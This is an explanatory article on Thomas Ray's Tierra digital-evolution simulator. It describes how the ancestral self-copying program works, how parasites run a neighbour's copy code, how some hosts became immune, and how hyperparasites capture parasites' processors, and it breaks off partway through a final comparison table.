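# Parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters in the Tierra digital-evolution system

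## What was Tierra, and how did its programs copy themselves?

Tierra was a simulated computer in which short machine-code programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time and memory. The ecologist Thomas S. Ray wrote it at the University of Delaware around 1990 and named it after the Spanish word for Earth. Each run usually started from one hand-written program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Some of the copies contained errors. Most altered programs failed, some still worked, and a few copied themselves faster than the original. Because memory soon ran out, the better copiers replaced the worse ones. Tierra belongs to artificial life, a field whose researchers build systems with some of the properties of living things.

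Tierra attracted attention for what the descendants of that first program did. Some reproduced by running other programs' copying code, some captured the processors of the programs that did this, and at least one lineage doubled its share of processor time by claiming more memory than it needed. Ray had written none of these behaviours into the system. Whether they were the evolution he wanted or just ways of exploiting how the simulator allocated resources depends a good deal on the simulator's rules, so this section starts with those rules.

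Ray called the self-copying programs "creatures". Here, a creature is a program together with its simulated processor and the memory it holds, and the term does not imply that a creature is alive.

### Why Ray built a computer inside a computer

Ray, who had trained as an ecologist and evolutionist, complained that because all known life presumably belongs to one family tree, nobody can tell which of its features would turn up in any form of life and which are peculiar to Earth. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) proposed to create a second case, a population that replicated and evolved inside a computer under its own physics and chemistry. Several other researchers were trying to get replication to arise spontaneously from simple ingredients, but Ray would write the first replicator by hand and see what descended from it.

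Self-copying programs existed before Tierra. In Core War, a game that A. K. Dewdney described in *Scientific American* in 1984, players write programs that fight one another in a shared block of memory, and some of those programs copy themselves. Computer viruses and worms also copy themselves, but on real machines. Like Core War, Tierra puts many machine-code programs in one memory, each within reach of the others. But in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray pointed out that Core War programs and viruses replicate without evolving, and he thought they were unlikely ever to evolve.

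Ray thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve. Almost none of the possible sequences of instructions are working programs, so a random change to a working program nearly always breaks it, leaving natural selection few working variants to choose from. Simulating a computer let Ray design a machine language that tolerated random changes better.

Using a simulated computer was also safer. Self-copying code that evolved on real hardware might become a constantly changing virus that could be very hard to eradicate. Inside a simulated computer, the same code is only data, and Ray compared its danger to that of a word processor's text file. A simulated machine could also be moved to new hardware as the old became obsolete, which gave Ray another reason to use one. He conceded that both concerns might be moot if real machine code was too brittle to evolve.

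Ray developed most of Tierra on a Toshiba laptop with a 20 MHz processor, which executed a little over 12 million Tierran instructions an hour. For long runs he used larger machines that executed about a million a minute, so a run of a billion instructions took about 17 hours.

### The soup, the processors and the instructions

All the creatures live in one block of memory, which Ray called the soup. In most of his runs it had room for 60,000 instructions. Each creature occupies a stretch of it and has its own virtual processor. A single real processor runs these virtual processors in turn.

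A virtual processor has four registers, which are slots that each hold one number. Two of them, ax and bx, hold addresses in the soup. The third, cx, holds a quantity, usually a size, and the fourth, dx, has almost no use. The processor also has a stack, where a program can store up to ten numbers and retrieve them later, and a flag that records whether the last instruction failed. An instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the instruction at that address, executes it and moves the pointer forward by one. Jump and call instructions move the pointer to a different address instead.

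Ray departed from ordinary machine code in two ways. First, he used far fewer instructions, counting each combination of instruction and operand (a number built into the instruction, such as the address to jump to) as a separate instruction. Some versions of redcode, Core War's language, seem to have only about ten basic instructions, but most of these take operands, and Ray put the total at about 10¹¹. A random change in such a language picks from an enormous set of mostly useless alternatives. Tierra has 32 instructions and no numeric operands, so five bits specify an instruction completely. Ray chose a number of that order because the genetic code is of similar size, with 64 codons that cells translate into 20 amino acids.

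Tierra's instructions have no operands, so a program has to build any number it needs. The ancestor, Ray's hand-written first creature, builds the number four at the start of its code. One instruction sets the cx register to zero, the next flips the lowest bit to make it one, and two left shifts each double it.

The second departure concerns addresses. In ordinary machine code, a jump specifies its destination by number, so inserting or deleting a single instruction can make the number wrong. Tierra has two instructions that do nothing when executed, nop0 and nop1, and a run of them forms a pattern that Ray called a template. A jump or call instruction is followed by a template, and the system searches the soup for the complementary pattern, with the 0s and 1s swapped. Ray borrowed the idea from molecular biology, where diffusion brings two protein molecules together and they bind because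 their surfaces fit, without either needing the other's coordinates.

The ancestor's call to its copying code shows how a template search works. *Assembler source code for the ancestral creature* (Ray, 1995) lists the ancestor's instructions with comments, numbered from 0 to 79. Instruction 28 is a call, and instructions 29 to 32 are the template 0011, so the search looks for the complement, 1100. According to the program's documentation, *Tierra Simulator V5.0* (Ray, 1998), the search starts just beyond the template on either side, looks forward first, and then alternates between one step back and one step ahead. Here it starts at instruction 34 going forward and at 24 going backward. It meets 1101 going backward and 0010 going forward, neither of which matches, and then finds 1100 at instructions 40 to 43. The call stores a return address on the stack, and the instruction pointer moves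 to instruction 44, the first after the match, where the copying code begins to run.

If no complement lies within the search limit, which Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions, the call fails, the processor sets its error flag, and execution continues with the next instruction. Because the limit is several times the length of the ancestor, a search can extend beyond the creature that started it.

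It is hard to say how much of Tierra's success came from its small instruction set and its templates. Ray acknowledged that the first instruction set he designed had worked with the first creature he designed, so he did not know which features were necessary for evolution, let alone which design would be best. His reasons for choosing these two features are plausible, but at that stage he had not compared the design with alternatives.

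### What a creature can do to its neighbours

In Core War, programs can overwrite each other, so structures that come into contact tend to destroy one another. Ray wanted an equivalent of a cell membrane, so Tierra's operating system, the layer of the simulator that allots memory and time, gives each creature exclusive permission to write in the memory it holds. A creature can hold at most two blocks of memory: the one it was born in, which Ray called the mother cell, and one for its offspring, the daughter cell.

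The protection covers only writing, so any creature's processor can read and execute another creature's code. Ray called the membrane "semi-permeable" for this reason.

Later documentation shows that this was an optional setting. By 1998 Tierra had separate switches for protection against reading, writing and execution, and the distributed version had only write protection turned on. Ray explained that each kind of protection slowed the simulator and that write protection was the only kind anyone was likely to use. Free memory, which no creature holds, was unprotected in the sample settings.

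The ancestor calls its copying code by searching for the nearest 1100 template within range, regardless of which creature's memory contains it. The nearest one is normally the ancestor's own, twelve places further on. A creature that had lost its copying code could find a neighbour's template and run the neighbour's code instead, as the first parasites did.

### How the ancestor makes a copy

Ray named the ancestor 0080aaa. Every creature's name gave its size in instructions, followed by three letters to distinguish it from other programs of the same size. He had written the ancestor as a test program while debugging the simulator. In *The Tierran Ancestor*, Ray (1995) stressed that he had not designed in any function beyond self-replication or any particular capacity to evolve.

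Suppose an ancestor occupies addresses 1000 to 1079 in the soup. It contains no record of its location or length, so it has to calculate both. Its first four instructions are the template 1111. One search instruction looks backward for that template and puts the address just past it, 1004, in ax. The program subtracts 4, a number it built earlier, and copies the result, 1000, into bx. Another search looks forward for the template 1110, which marks the end, and puts 1079 in ax. One filler instruction follows the end template and keeps it from merging with the beginning template of the next creature in memory. The program adds 1 to include the filler, then subtracts 1000 from 1080 and stores its size, 80, in cx.

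The next instruction, mal (for memory allocation), requests a block of that size from the operating system, which finds free space and returns its address in ax. The three registers now hold everything that copying requires:

- ax: where the daughter begins
- bx: where the mother begins
- cx: how many instructions there are to copy

The program then calls the copy procedure, which first saves the three registers on the stack because copying will change them. Its central loop copies the instruction at the address in bx to the address in ax and subtracts one from cx. If cx has reached zero, the loop ends. Otherwise the program adds one to both ax and bx and jumps back to the start of the loop. When the loop ends, the procedure restores the saved values and returns to the point after the call.

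The next instruction is divide. The operating system withdraws the mother's permission to write in the new block, creates a processor for the daughter and starts it running. The mother then jumps back to the memory request to start another copy. It doesn't need to find its beginning and end again, because the restored registers still hold its address in bx and its size in cx.

Ray reported that the ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one. Counting the steps in the program listing gives the same figures. Each of the first 79 passes through the copy loop takes ten steps, including four do-nothing instructions that the processor passes through on its way to the end of the loop. The last pass takes four, so the loop accounts for 79 × 10 + 4 = 794 of the 813 steps. The other 19 steps are for the jump back, the memory request, the call, saving and restoring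 the registers, a few template instructions and the division. The first copy takes 26 more steps because it includes 27 steps of self-measurement but no jump back.

The 1998 documentation gives 827 and 809 steps for the same 80 instructions. By then the processor skipped the template after a search or a call, which accounts exactly for the 12 and 4 steps saved. The difference is trivial, but it shows that "Tierra" names a series of versions. The published results on parasites and their successors come from the early one.

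Almost all the steps, then, occur in the loop, and their number grows in proportion to the creature's length. A creature with the ancestor's code pattern and *s* instructions would need about 10*s* + 13 steps for each later copy, so one half as long would need about half as many.

A single ancestor in an empty soup multiplies to about 375 creatures within about 400,000 instructions, or roughly two minutes on Ray's laptop. Their code takes up 30,000 places, half of the soup, and most of the other memory in use belongs to daughters that their mothers have not finished copying. From then on, a creature can find space for a daughter only if others die.

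### Dividing the processor's time

Tierra's operating system keeps the creatures in a circular queue, and a routine Ray called the slicer gives each a short turn of processor time. A newborn joins the queue just ahead of its mother, which puts it last in line after her current turn. As long as a turn is short compared with the time a creature needs to reproduce, this approximates all the creatures running at once.

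The length of a turn can depend on a creature's size:

turn length ∝ size^*p*

where *p* is a number that the experimenter sets, the slicer power. Since the cost of a copy grows roughly in proportion to size, *p* determines whether small or large creatures have the advantage. Take two creatures with the same kind of copy loop, one of 80 instructions and one of 40.

| Slicer power | Turn of the 80 compared with the 40 | Turns the 80 needs per copy, compared with the 40 | Which size it favours |
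|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all turns equal) | the same | about twice as many | small |
| 1 | twice as long | about the same | neither |
| 2 | four times as long | about half as many | large |

A power below one favours small creatures, and a power above one favours large ones. At exactly one, an instruction's chance of being executed does not depend on the size of the creature containing it. Ray called this setting size-neutral.

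Ray defined a creature's size as the size of the memory block allocated to it, which he said usually equals the length of its genome, the sequence of instructions it copies. The two are equal in the ancestor because it measures its own length and requests exactly that much memory, but the machine does not require them to be equal in every descendant.

The 1998 version could randomize the length of a turn. In its sample settings, each turn is a random number of instructions between zero and fifty, averaging 25, regardless of the program's size. An ancestor would need more than thirty such turns to make one copy of itself.

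### Making room

If creatures only multiplied, they would fill the soup and everything would stop. When memory reaches a set level, for example 80 per cent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper begins to kill creatures. It kills a creature by releasing its memory and removing it from the queues. The dead creature's code stays in the soup, where it can still be read and executed, until another creature's daughter overwrites it.

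The reaper works through a queue of its own, and Ray (1995), in *Mortality*, gave the rules for it. A creature enters at the bottom when it is born. The reaper always kills the creature at the top. In between, a creature's place changes with its conduct:

- When it executes an instruction that produces an error, it moves up one place, unless the creature ahead of it has accumulated more errors.
- When it succeeds at either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error, it moves down one place, unless it has accumulated more errors than the creature below it.

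The paper doesn't name the two instructions, but the documentation identifies them as mal, which requests memory, and divide, which releases the daughter. In the 1998 version, mal fails if a creature requests no memory, already holds a second block of exactly the size requested, or requests more than a set multiple of its own size, normally three. Divide fails if the daughter is too small or if the mother has copied too little into her. So a creature moves away from death by completing the main steps of reproduction, up to two places for each daughter.

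The ancestor makes no errors in a normal cycle, but it still dies. Each death at the top of the queue moves the remaining programs up one place, and newborns keep joining at the bottom. The ancestor moves back only two places for each daughter it produces, which is not enough to offset this. According to Ray, vigorous programs live longer, but the risk of death generally rises with age. Just after the soup fills, most programs reproduce only once before the reaper removes them.

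In the sample settings of 1998, the reaper chooses at random from the top 30 per cent of the queue, so the order matters less than in the version Ray described in 1991.

### Where the variation comes from

With perfect copying, the soup would fill with ancestors and stay that way. Ray introduced change by three routes.

In background mutation, the operating system flips random bits anywhere in the soup, generally about one for every 10,000 instructions that the whole system executes. Ray likened this to the effect of cosmic rays. The soup's 60,000 instructions contain 300,000 bits, and a single ancestor accounts for 400 of them, so each flip has about one chance in 750 of hitting a particular creature of that size. Even so, a creature that the reaper never reached would eventually mutate to death.

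Copying errors are more frequent. As a mother program copies its code, the system flips a bit in about one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. For an 80-instruction genome, this alters about one daughter in every 12 to 31.

Each instruction is a five-bit code, so flipping one bit can turn it into any of five others. For nop0, whose bits are all zero, one of these flips gives nop1, and the other four give instructions that do something, such as setting cx to zero or adding one to ax. These flips matter because 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions are do-nothing instructions, grouped into twelve templates of four. A mutation in a template is likely to redirect a search or make it fail, but it leaves the surrounding code intact.

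The third source is flawed execution. Most instructions occasionally give a slightly wrong result. For example, an increment may add two or nothing instead of one, and a left shift may move the bits by two places or not at all. The experimenter can change the rates of all three sources. In one run that Ray described, a flaw affected a line of creatures about once every six generations, compared with once every four for copying errors and once every eight for background mutation. Flaws were rarer in a sample run from the later documentation, whose output implies about one flaw per 48,600 instructions executed.

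A flaw doesn't change the code of the creature in which it occurs, but it can have lasting effects on the offspring. Suppose that partway through copying, the step that should move bx forward by one moves it by two. The daughter then lacks one instruction, and every instruction after the gap sits one place too early. This would probably be fatal if the program used numeric addresses, but template searches still find their targets, and the daughter measures its own length as 79 instead of 80. If the lost instruction was dispensable, the daughter reproduces as a creature of size 79. Ray noted that the flaw rate had a "profound effect" on how fast creatures shrank when the settings favoured small size, and deletions of this kind are probably part of the reason.

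### Selection without a score

In most evolutionary programs of the time, the simulator rated each data structure in a population by a formula the programmer had chosen, then copied those with the best ratings. Tierra has no such formula. Its operating system records every birth and death and the code of the more successful creatures, but it does not use these records to decide which creatures reproduce. A creature leaves descendants if and only if some processor executes the instructions that copy it. Ray concluded that each creature defines its own fitness function locally, in relation to its surroundings, and that those surroundings include the other creatures.

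Tierra doesn't award its creatures points, but its operating system still decides how long a turn lasts, how much memory a creature may hold and which creature dies next. Those decisions determine which ways of copying succeed. Ray described the conditions that the ancestor first faced in terms of copying efficiency under the rules of the slicer and the reaper. With the slicer power below one, for instance, small creatures become more common, just as they would if the program awarded points for being small.

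## How could a program without copying code reproduce?

The parasite that Ray described most fully, 0045aaa, is 45 instructions long and has no copy procedure. Its code differs from the ancestor's first 45 instructions by one bit. It can't reproduce alone in the soup, but it can near an ancestor because its processor runs the ancestor's copying code. Under some settings, it reproduces much faster than the ancestor.

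### One flipped bit

In the ancestor, the template 1100 marks the start of the copy procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the creature. The two differ only in the third place, which in the copy procedure's template is instruction 42, a nop0. If a mutation flips the lowest bit of that instruction, it becomes a nop1 and the template becomes 1110. The creature then has two end markers, a false one at instructions 40 to 43 and the true one at 75 to 78.

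Suppose a creature with this mutation is born at addresses 1000 to 1079. Like any ancestor, it begins by measuring itself. It searches forward for 1110 and stops at the first match, which is now the false marker at 1040 to 1043. This puts 1044 in the ax register instead of 1079. The program adds 1, subtracts its starting address and gets a size of 45 instead of 80. It therefore requests 45 places for its daughter and copies only instructions 0 to 44.

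The mutant has to run another creature's copy procedure even to make its first short daughter. Its call instruction searches for the pattern 1100, which appears only once in the ancestor's code, in the template that the mutation changed. The mutant still has the rest of its copy procedure but can no longer call it. Ray doesn't describe this step, but it follows from his listing of the code.

That daughter is 0045aaa. It has the code to measure itself, request memory, call a copy procedure and divide, but it lacks the copy procedure. The altered template now marks its actual end, and instruction 44, which used to be the first step of the copy procedure, replaces the filler instruction at the end. The program therefore correctly measures itself as 45 instructions long, and its own daughters are the same size.

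Flipping the lowest bit of instruction 42 cuts a creature off from its copy procedure and shortens it by almost half. Most other flips in the same template would also cut the creature off from that procedure, but it would still measure itself as 80 instructions long and take just as long to copy.

At the mutation rates Ray usually set, this flip should occur about once every three to five million instructions. A copying error should flip the bit in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 daughters, and a full soup produces roughly 1,000 daughters per million instructions. Background mutation should flip it in one of the roughly 375 adults once every eight million instructions. This rough estimate agrees with Ray's observation that parasites typically begin to emerge within the first few million instructions of a run. In a sample log in Ray's 1998 documentation, a creature named 0045aaa had 14 living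 adults soon after the four-millionth instruction.

Ray's saved genotypes also suggest that this is a common route to a small creature. Over several days, the system saved more than 29,000 genotypes. Of these, 191 were size 45, while no other size below 74 had more than 17.

### Running a neighbour's code

Suppose 0045aaa occupies addresses 2000 to 2044 and an ancestor occupies the next 80 places, 2045 to 2124. The parasite measures itself, requests 45 places and receives a block starting at 5000. Its registers now hold the values needed for copying: 5000 in ax, 2000 in bx and 45 in cx.

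The parasite's call instruction then searches outward for 1100. Nothing in the parasite's own code matches, so the search continues past the end of that code and into the ancestor, where it finds 1100 at addresses 2085 to 2088. The call stores the return address, 2033, on the parasite's stack and moves the parasite's instruction pointer to 2089, the first working instruction of the ancestor's copy procedure.

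The copy procedure uses the registers of whichever processor is running it, regardless of which creature the code belongs to. When the parasite's processor runs the ancestor's code, it therefore copies the parasite's genome. The jumps inside the loop search for the nearest matching templates, which are the ancestor's own, so the loop works as it does for the ancestor. When it ends, the return instruction takes the address 2033 off the stack and sends the pointer back to the parasite's divide instruction. The daughter receives a processor, and the parasite jumps back to request memory again.

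Write protection does not prevent any of this, since the parasite writes only into the block that it has just obtained.

The 1998 documentation includes a display from Ray's debugger, a tool for following one creature's processor step by step. The display happens to catch a 0045aaa partway through copying itself:

| Item | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the parasite | 12595 | its instruction 0 |
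| Instruction pointer | 12572 | 23 places before the parasite begins, in another creature's code |
| bx | 12632 | the parasite's instruction 37, the latest one copied |
| ax | 30236 | the same place in the daughter, which begins at 30199 |
| cx | 7 | instructions left to copy |
| Return address on the stack | 12628 | the parasite's divide instruction |

The values are consistent with one another. The parasite has copied 38 of its 45 instructions and reduced cx to 7, but it has not yet moved ax and bx forward. The pointer is at a nop1, and the ancestor's copy loop has exactly one nop1 between those two steps. The host here lies before the parasite in memory, which makes no difference because the search goes both ways.

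The daughter in the display is more than 17,000 places from its mother. That is far beyond the search limit, so the daughter would have to find a different host.

### Dead and unfinished code

The nearest match for a parasite's call may be in the remains of a dead creature or in an incomplete daughter. A parasite can often use such code, but not reliably.

Ray described parasites as sloppy replicators that moved pieces of code between creatures, "causing rather massive rearrangements of the genomes". Once a soup contained them, it could evolve without bit flips or flawed instructions. Ray compared this to sex because it combined code from different creatures, though in the later documentation he called it "primitive and disorganized". He had not worked out the mechanism, but he thought the likely cause was that parasites cannot distinguish live code from dead or embryonic code.

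The rules allow one way this could happen, although Ray did not report a case of it. In the 1998 version, a creature could normally divide once it had copied enough instructions to fill 70 per cent of the daughter. The rest of the daughter's memory could still contain whatever was there before. Suppose a parasite is running a dead host's copy loop, and another creature's daughter overwrites the loop when the parasite has copied three-quarters of its genome. The parasite then runs whatever code is now there. If it reaches a divide instruction, the parasite's daughter may start with three-quarters of the parasite's genome and a last quarter left by a dead creature. This would at least explain why parasites cause more scrambling than ordinary creatures, whose copying code normally remains intact for as long as they live.

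### What the host loses

The host loses very little directly. The parasite does not change the host's code or take any of its memory, and it runs the copy loop during its own turns of processor time. Several parasites can run the same loop at once, even while the host is running it, because each processor has its own registers and its own place in the code.

Parasites harm hosts by competing with them. Parasites and their daughters occupy memory, so the reaper removes other creatures, including some hosts, to make room. Parasites also take turns on the processor. The run in the debugger display had 679 living adults, compared with about 375 in a normal soup full of ancestors. If that run's soup was the usual size and every turn was equally long, each host got only a little over half the processor time it would have had among ancestors alone.

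Hosts compete with parasites for memory and processor time whether or not the parasites use their code. A creature in the same soup but out of the parasites' reach would lose just as much of both as one whose copy procedure they used constantly.

Ray therefore called such creatures "obligate commensal parasites". "Obligate" means that they cannot reproduce without a host, and ecologists call an organism "commensal" if it benefits from another without helping or harming it. The phrase is a little awkward because biologists usually reserve "parasite" for organisms that harm their hosts, but it fits what happens in the code.

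### How much faster is the parasite?

Ray wrote that 0045aaa had a competitive advantage over the ancestor in an environment that favoured small creatures. The parasite runs the ancestor's copy loop and its other steps are the same, so the earlier formula of 10*s* + 13 gives about 463 steps for each later daughter, compared with the ancestor's 813.

The saving depends on the slicer. The following figures are estimates from the program listing, not measurements by Ray, and assume the parasite always has a host within reach.

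| Length of a turn | Turns per daughter, 0080aaa | Turns per daughter, 0045aaa | Parasite daughters for each ancestor daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 instructions for every creature | 32.5 | 18.5 | 1.76 |
| Equal to the creature's size (size-neutral) | 10.2 | 10.3 | 0.99 |

With equal turns, the parasite produces about seven daughters in the time the ancestor takes to produce four. Under the size-neutral rule, it loses this advantage because its turns are shorter in almost the same proportion as its genome. It reproduces slightly more slowly than the ancestor, since the steps outside the copy loop make up a larger share of its work. With a slicer power of one half, it would reproduce about 1.3 times as fast as the ancestor.

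0045aaa gains its speed from its small size, which borrowing makes possible by letting it leave out the copy procedure. An ancestor that somehow fitted a working copy procedure into 45 instructions of similar code would reproduce just as quickly. The slicer determines whether being smaller is an advantage.

Ray had explored in detail only communities under selection for small size, where parasites of this kind do best. The large numbers of parasites he observed are therefore weak evidence of how common they would be under a size-neutral rule.

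### When hosts become scarce

Even with equal turns, parasites cannot take over the soup completely. As they become more common and hosts less so, more of them are born too far from any copy procedure to use it. If only a fraction *f* of the parasites can reach one, they reproduce on average at 1.76*f* times the ancestor's rate. On the estimate above, parasites would produce daughters more slowly than hosts once fewer than about 57 per cent of them could reach a copy procedure. Ecologists call this kind of effect density dependence, because the organisms' success depends on how common they are.

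When a parasite has no host, its call fails, and its processor goes on to the divide instruction, which also fails because the daughter is still empty. The program then jumps back and requests memory. Under the 1998 rules this request fails too, because the parasite already holds a block of that size. Three of the loop's four steps therefore produce errors, so with an average turn of 25 instructions, the parasite would accumulate about 18 errors per turn.

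Ray reported that these errors moved parasites without hosts to the top of the reaper's queue, where they died. The host population then recovered, he reported. With more hosts, more parasites could reproduce, and the cycle began again.

To study these interactions without evolution, Ray set the mutation rates to zero. Parasites still scrambled genomes, so he also required creatures to breed true. The later documentation describes a setting for this, which makes a division fail if the daughter's code differs from her mother's. In the ecological runs, therefore, only the number of creatures of each type could change.

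In one experiment, Ray placed a single 0045aaa between two ancestors. The two types settled into a stable cycle and coexisted indefinitely. He likened such cycles to the Lotka-Volterra model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s to describe predators and prey. In its simplest form, with *H* for the number of prey and *P* for the number of predators, the model is:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − *bHP*

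d*P*/d*t* = *cHP* − *mP*

The first equation gives the rate at which the prey population changes. Prey multiply at a rate *a*, and predators kill them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet, which the model takes to be proportional to *H* times *P*. In the second equation, predators reproduce in proportion to these meetings and die at a rate *m*. When prey are plentiful, predators increase. They then reduce the prey, run short of food and decline, and the prey recover.

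The second equation suits Tierra's parasites fairly well, since they reproduce only where they meet hosts and die out without them. The first fits less well. A predator kills the prey it meets, whereas 0045aaa does not directly damage its host and reduces the host population only by competing for memory and processor time. The model's prey could also multiply without limit in the absence of predators, while hosts in Tierra soon fill the soup. Ray reported the cycles but did not fit the equations to them, so the comparison is best read as a description of how the two populations rise and fall.

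### Parasites and the number of host sizes

Ray also tested whether parasites affected the variety of hosts in a soup. He first examined how hosts of different sizes competed without parasites, by starting soups with one creature of size 79 and one larger creature.

Small differences in size mattered little. Size 79 entered a stable cycle with size 80 and also with size 81. Sizes 79 and 82 cycled for about four million instructions and then fluctuated chaotically, but neither had an advantage. Size 79 had a clear advantage only against size 90. Size 93 died out after about six million instructions.

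Size 89 was an exception, disappearing in under a million instructions even though slightly larger creatures lasted longer. Ray called it a "metabolic cripple" because it executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to reproduce. This shows that efficient code could matter more to a creature than being a few instructions shorter.

For the main experiment, Ray ran a community of 20 host sizes for 30 million instructions, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. He then restarted the same community with one parasite genotype, 0045aaa, added and ran it for the same number of instructions. This time, 15 host sizes survived, along with the parasite.

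Ray said this "seems to be an example of a 'keystone' parasite effect". In ecology, a keystone species has an unusually large effect on the rest of its community. The classic example is a predator that eats the strongest competitor and keeps it from crowding out other species. Removing the predator reduces the number of species.

The numbers resemble that case, but it is not obvious why the same mechanism would work here. A keystone predator preserves variety by doing the most harm to the species that would otherwise win. To produce the same effect, 0045aaa would have to hold back small hosts more than large ones. Yet it does not directly harm the hosts it uses, and it competes with hosts of every size for memory and processor time. Ray did not explain how it might favour larger hosts.

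A simpler possibility is that the parasite only slowed the loss of variety. Ray measured time by the total number of instructions the system executed, and parasites used some of the 30 million. The hosts therefore had less processor time and probably went through fewer generations than in the run without parasites, so some of the larger sizes may have been declining but not yet extinct.

Ray described only one run with the parasite and one without it, so it is also unclear how much the number of surviving sizes would vary by chance. Repeating both runs would help clarify this. Comparing them after the same number of host generations, instead of the same number of instructions, would show whether the parasite did more than slow the competition.

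## How did hosts resist parasites and then take them over?

A parasite such as 0045aaa needs its host's code to copy the parasite's genome, send the instruction pointer back to the parasite, and leave the parasite's address and size in the registers. In some descendants of the ancestor, the copy procedure no longer did all three. Parasites died out among some of these creatures. Others, which Ray called hyperparasites, made a parasite's processor copy the hyperparasite's genome instead of the parasite's.

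### A host on which parasites died out

When Ray placed one parasite of genotype 0045aaa between two ancestors, the parasites and ancestors coexisted indefinitely. He repeated the experiment with two creatures of genotype 0079aab, which is one instruction shorter than the ancestor, and the parasite reproduced a little at first and then quickly died out.

The cause must be something in the code other than its length, because creatures of 79 and 80 instructions were evenly matched when Ray ran them together without parasites. Ray saw the same resistance in soups that were free to evolve. Creatures of size 79 dominated some of these soups for long periods, while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

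Ray claimed only that at least some genotypes of size 79 had "some measure of resistance". The caution was reasonable, since he reported testing only 0079aab, and one of his collections held 850 genotypes of that size.

### A parasite that could live on it

Parasites 51 instructions long occasionally invaded soups dominated by creatures 79 instructions long. Ray tested one of these parasites, 0051aao, against 0079aab, and the two entered a stable cycle, much as 0045aaa and the ancestor had.

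0051aao descended from 0045aaa in a single step, in which seven instructions "of unknown origin" replaced instruction 39. Ray also tested the fourteen genotypes labelled 0051aaa to 0051aan against the same host, and none could invade, so invasion depended on the particular code and not just on a length of 51 instructions.

The position of the insertion gives a clue to what it did. In 0045aaa, instruction 39 is a filler between the template that sends the parasite back to its memory request and the template that marks its end. The processor normally doesn't execute it, because the jump just before it succeeds. The seven new instructions could therefore matter either by changing where that jump goes, for example by lengthening its template, or by containing a template that some other search finds. Ray's papers do not identify the seven instructions.

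### How a host could be immune

Ray first reported these results without explaining them. His *Tierra Update* (autumn 1991), which announced that the program's source code was available, again described immune hosts and resistant parasites without giving a mechanism. Ray's *Synthetic Life* (1993) explained one kind of immunity.

The ancestor needs to measure itself only once because, after each copy, its copy procedure restores the registers that hold its address and size. The procedure does the same for a parasite that runs it. In the immune hosts whose mechanism Ray had worked out, the code does not retain the address and size. These hosts can still reproduce because they measure themselves again before every copy.

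Suppose that 0045aaa, at addresses 2000 to 2044, runs the copy procedure of such a host and copies itself into a block that starts at 5000. When the loop ends, bx holds 2044, the address of the last instruction copied, and cx holds zero. The pointer returns to the parasite's divide instruction, which releases a complete daughter. The parasite then jumps back to its memory request. Because cx is zero, it requests a block of size zero, and under the 1998 rules the request fails. The parasite still calls the copy procedure, with no block of its own to write in. The first pass through the loop lowers cx from zero to minus one, so the test for zero doesn't stop the loop.

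On this reading, each parasite becomes sterile after producing one daughter, which would fit what happened to 0045aaa beside 0079aab. A line that starts with one parasite would therefore never have more than one member that can still reproduce. It would end the first time a daughter is born too far from a host or dies too early to reproduce.

Ray noted that immunity has a "metabolic cost", meaning that the host uses more processor time for each copy. The ancestor's listing allows a rough estimate of the increase. If the ancestor jumped back to its beginning after each division, it would execute 836 instructions per copy instead of 813, an increase of just under 3 per cent. A host that no longer saved and restored its registers would avoid part of this increase.

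A parasite can get around this kind of immunity by also measuring itself again. The values that the host's code leaves in the registers then no longer matter, as long as the instruction pointer returns to the parasite. For 0045aaa, measuring again would add the same 23 instructions to the estimated 463 it executes per copy, an increase of about 5 per cent.

0079aab and 0051aao may have worked in these two ways. A jump to a creature's beginning takes five instructions, one for the jump and four for its template, so seven would be enough room for one. But Ray did not name either genotype when he described the mechanism, and he called it "one" immune mechanism, which leaves room for others. The software he distributed included the code of 0079aab, so anyone with the files could check whether its copy procedure restores the registers. The documentation's list of creatures does not include 0051aao,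 and how that parasite overcame its host's resistance remains unexplained.

### How a hyperparasite captures a processor

The hyperparasite that Ray described, 0080gai, is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. Ray attributed its effect on parasites to two changes. When its copy loop ends, the program jumps to a fixed place in its own reproduction loop instead of returning to whatever called it. It also measures itself again after every reproduction.

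Neither change stops the hyperparasite from reproducing alone. After copying, its processor jumps to the divide instruction, where it would have returned anyway, then measures the hyperparasite and starts again. The changes matter when a parasite's processor runs this code.

Suppose the parasite 0045aaa is again at addresses 2000 to 2044 and the hyperparasite 0080gai occupies the next 80, 2045 to 2124. The parasite measures itself, receives a block at 5000 and calls the nearest copy procedure, which is the hyperparasite's. The call puts the return address 2033 on the parasite's stack. The copy loop then copies the parasite's genome, as the ancestor's would.

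In Ray's flow chart of the hyperparasite, the jump out of the loop then searches backward for the template 0011, and the nearest one follows the hyperparasite's own call instruction. The pointer therefore resumes at the hyperparasite's divide instruction, and the return address stays on the stack unused. Another backward jump takes the pointer to the hyperparasite's beginning, where the self-measurement code starts. That code searches outward from the pointer, so it finds the hyperparasite's two end markers, even though a parasite's processor is running it.

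The table follows the parasite's registers through these steps. The addresses are invented, and the order of the steps comes from the flow chart.

| What the parasite's processor has just done | bx | cx | Memory held for a daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the copy procedure | 2000 | 45 | 5000–5044 |
| Finished the copy loop | 2044 | 0 | 5000–5044, containing a parasite |
| Executed the hyperparasite's divide instruction | 2044 | 0 | none |
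| Run the hyperparasite's self-measurement | 2045 | 80 | none |
| Requested memory again | 2045 | 80 | 7000–7079 |
| Finished the copy loop again | 2124 | 0 | 7000–7079, containing a hyperparasite |

The parasite gets one copy of itself. The divide instruction comes before the self-measurement and applies to the creature whose processor executes it, so it releases the parasite's daughter. The hyperparasite's address and size replace the parasite's only after that. Ray later confirmed that hyperparasites let the parasite use their code "for a single replication".

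After that, the parasite's processor keeps copying the hyperparasite. The memory rules allow this even though the daughter is larger than the parasite. In the 1998 version, a creature of 45 instructions could request up to 135 places in memory, well above the 80 it needs here.

A parasite's later turns therefore depend on what the host's code does after the first copy:

| Host | Where the pointer goes after copying | bx and cx when the parasite's processor next requests memory | What its later turns produce |
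|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | the parasite's divide instruction | 2000 and 45 | parasites |
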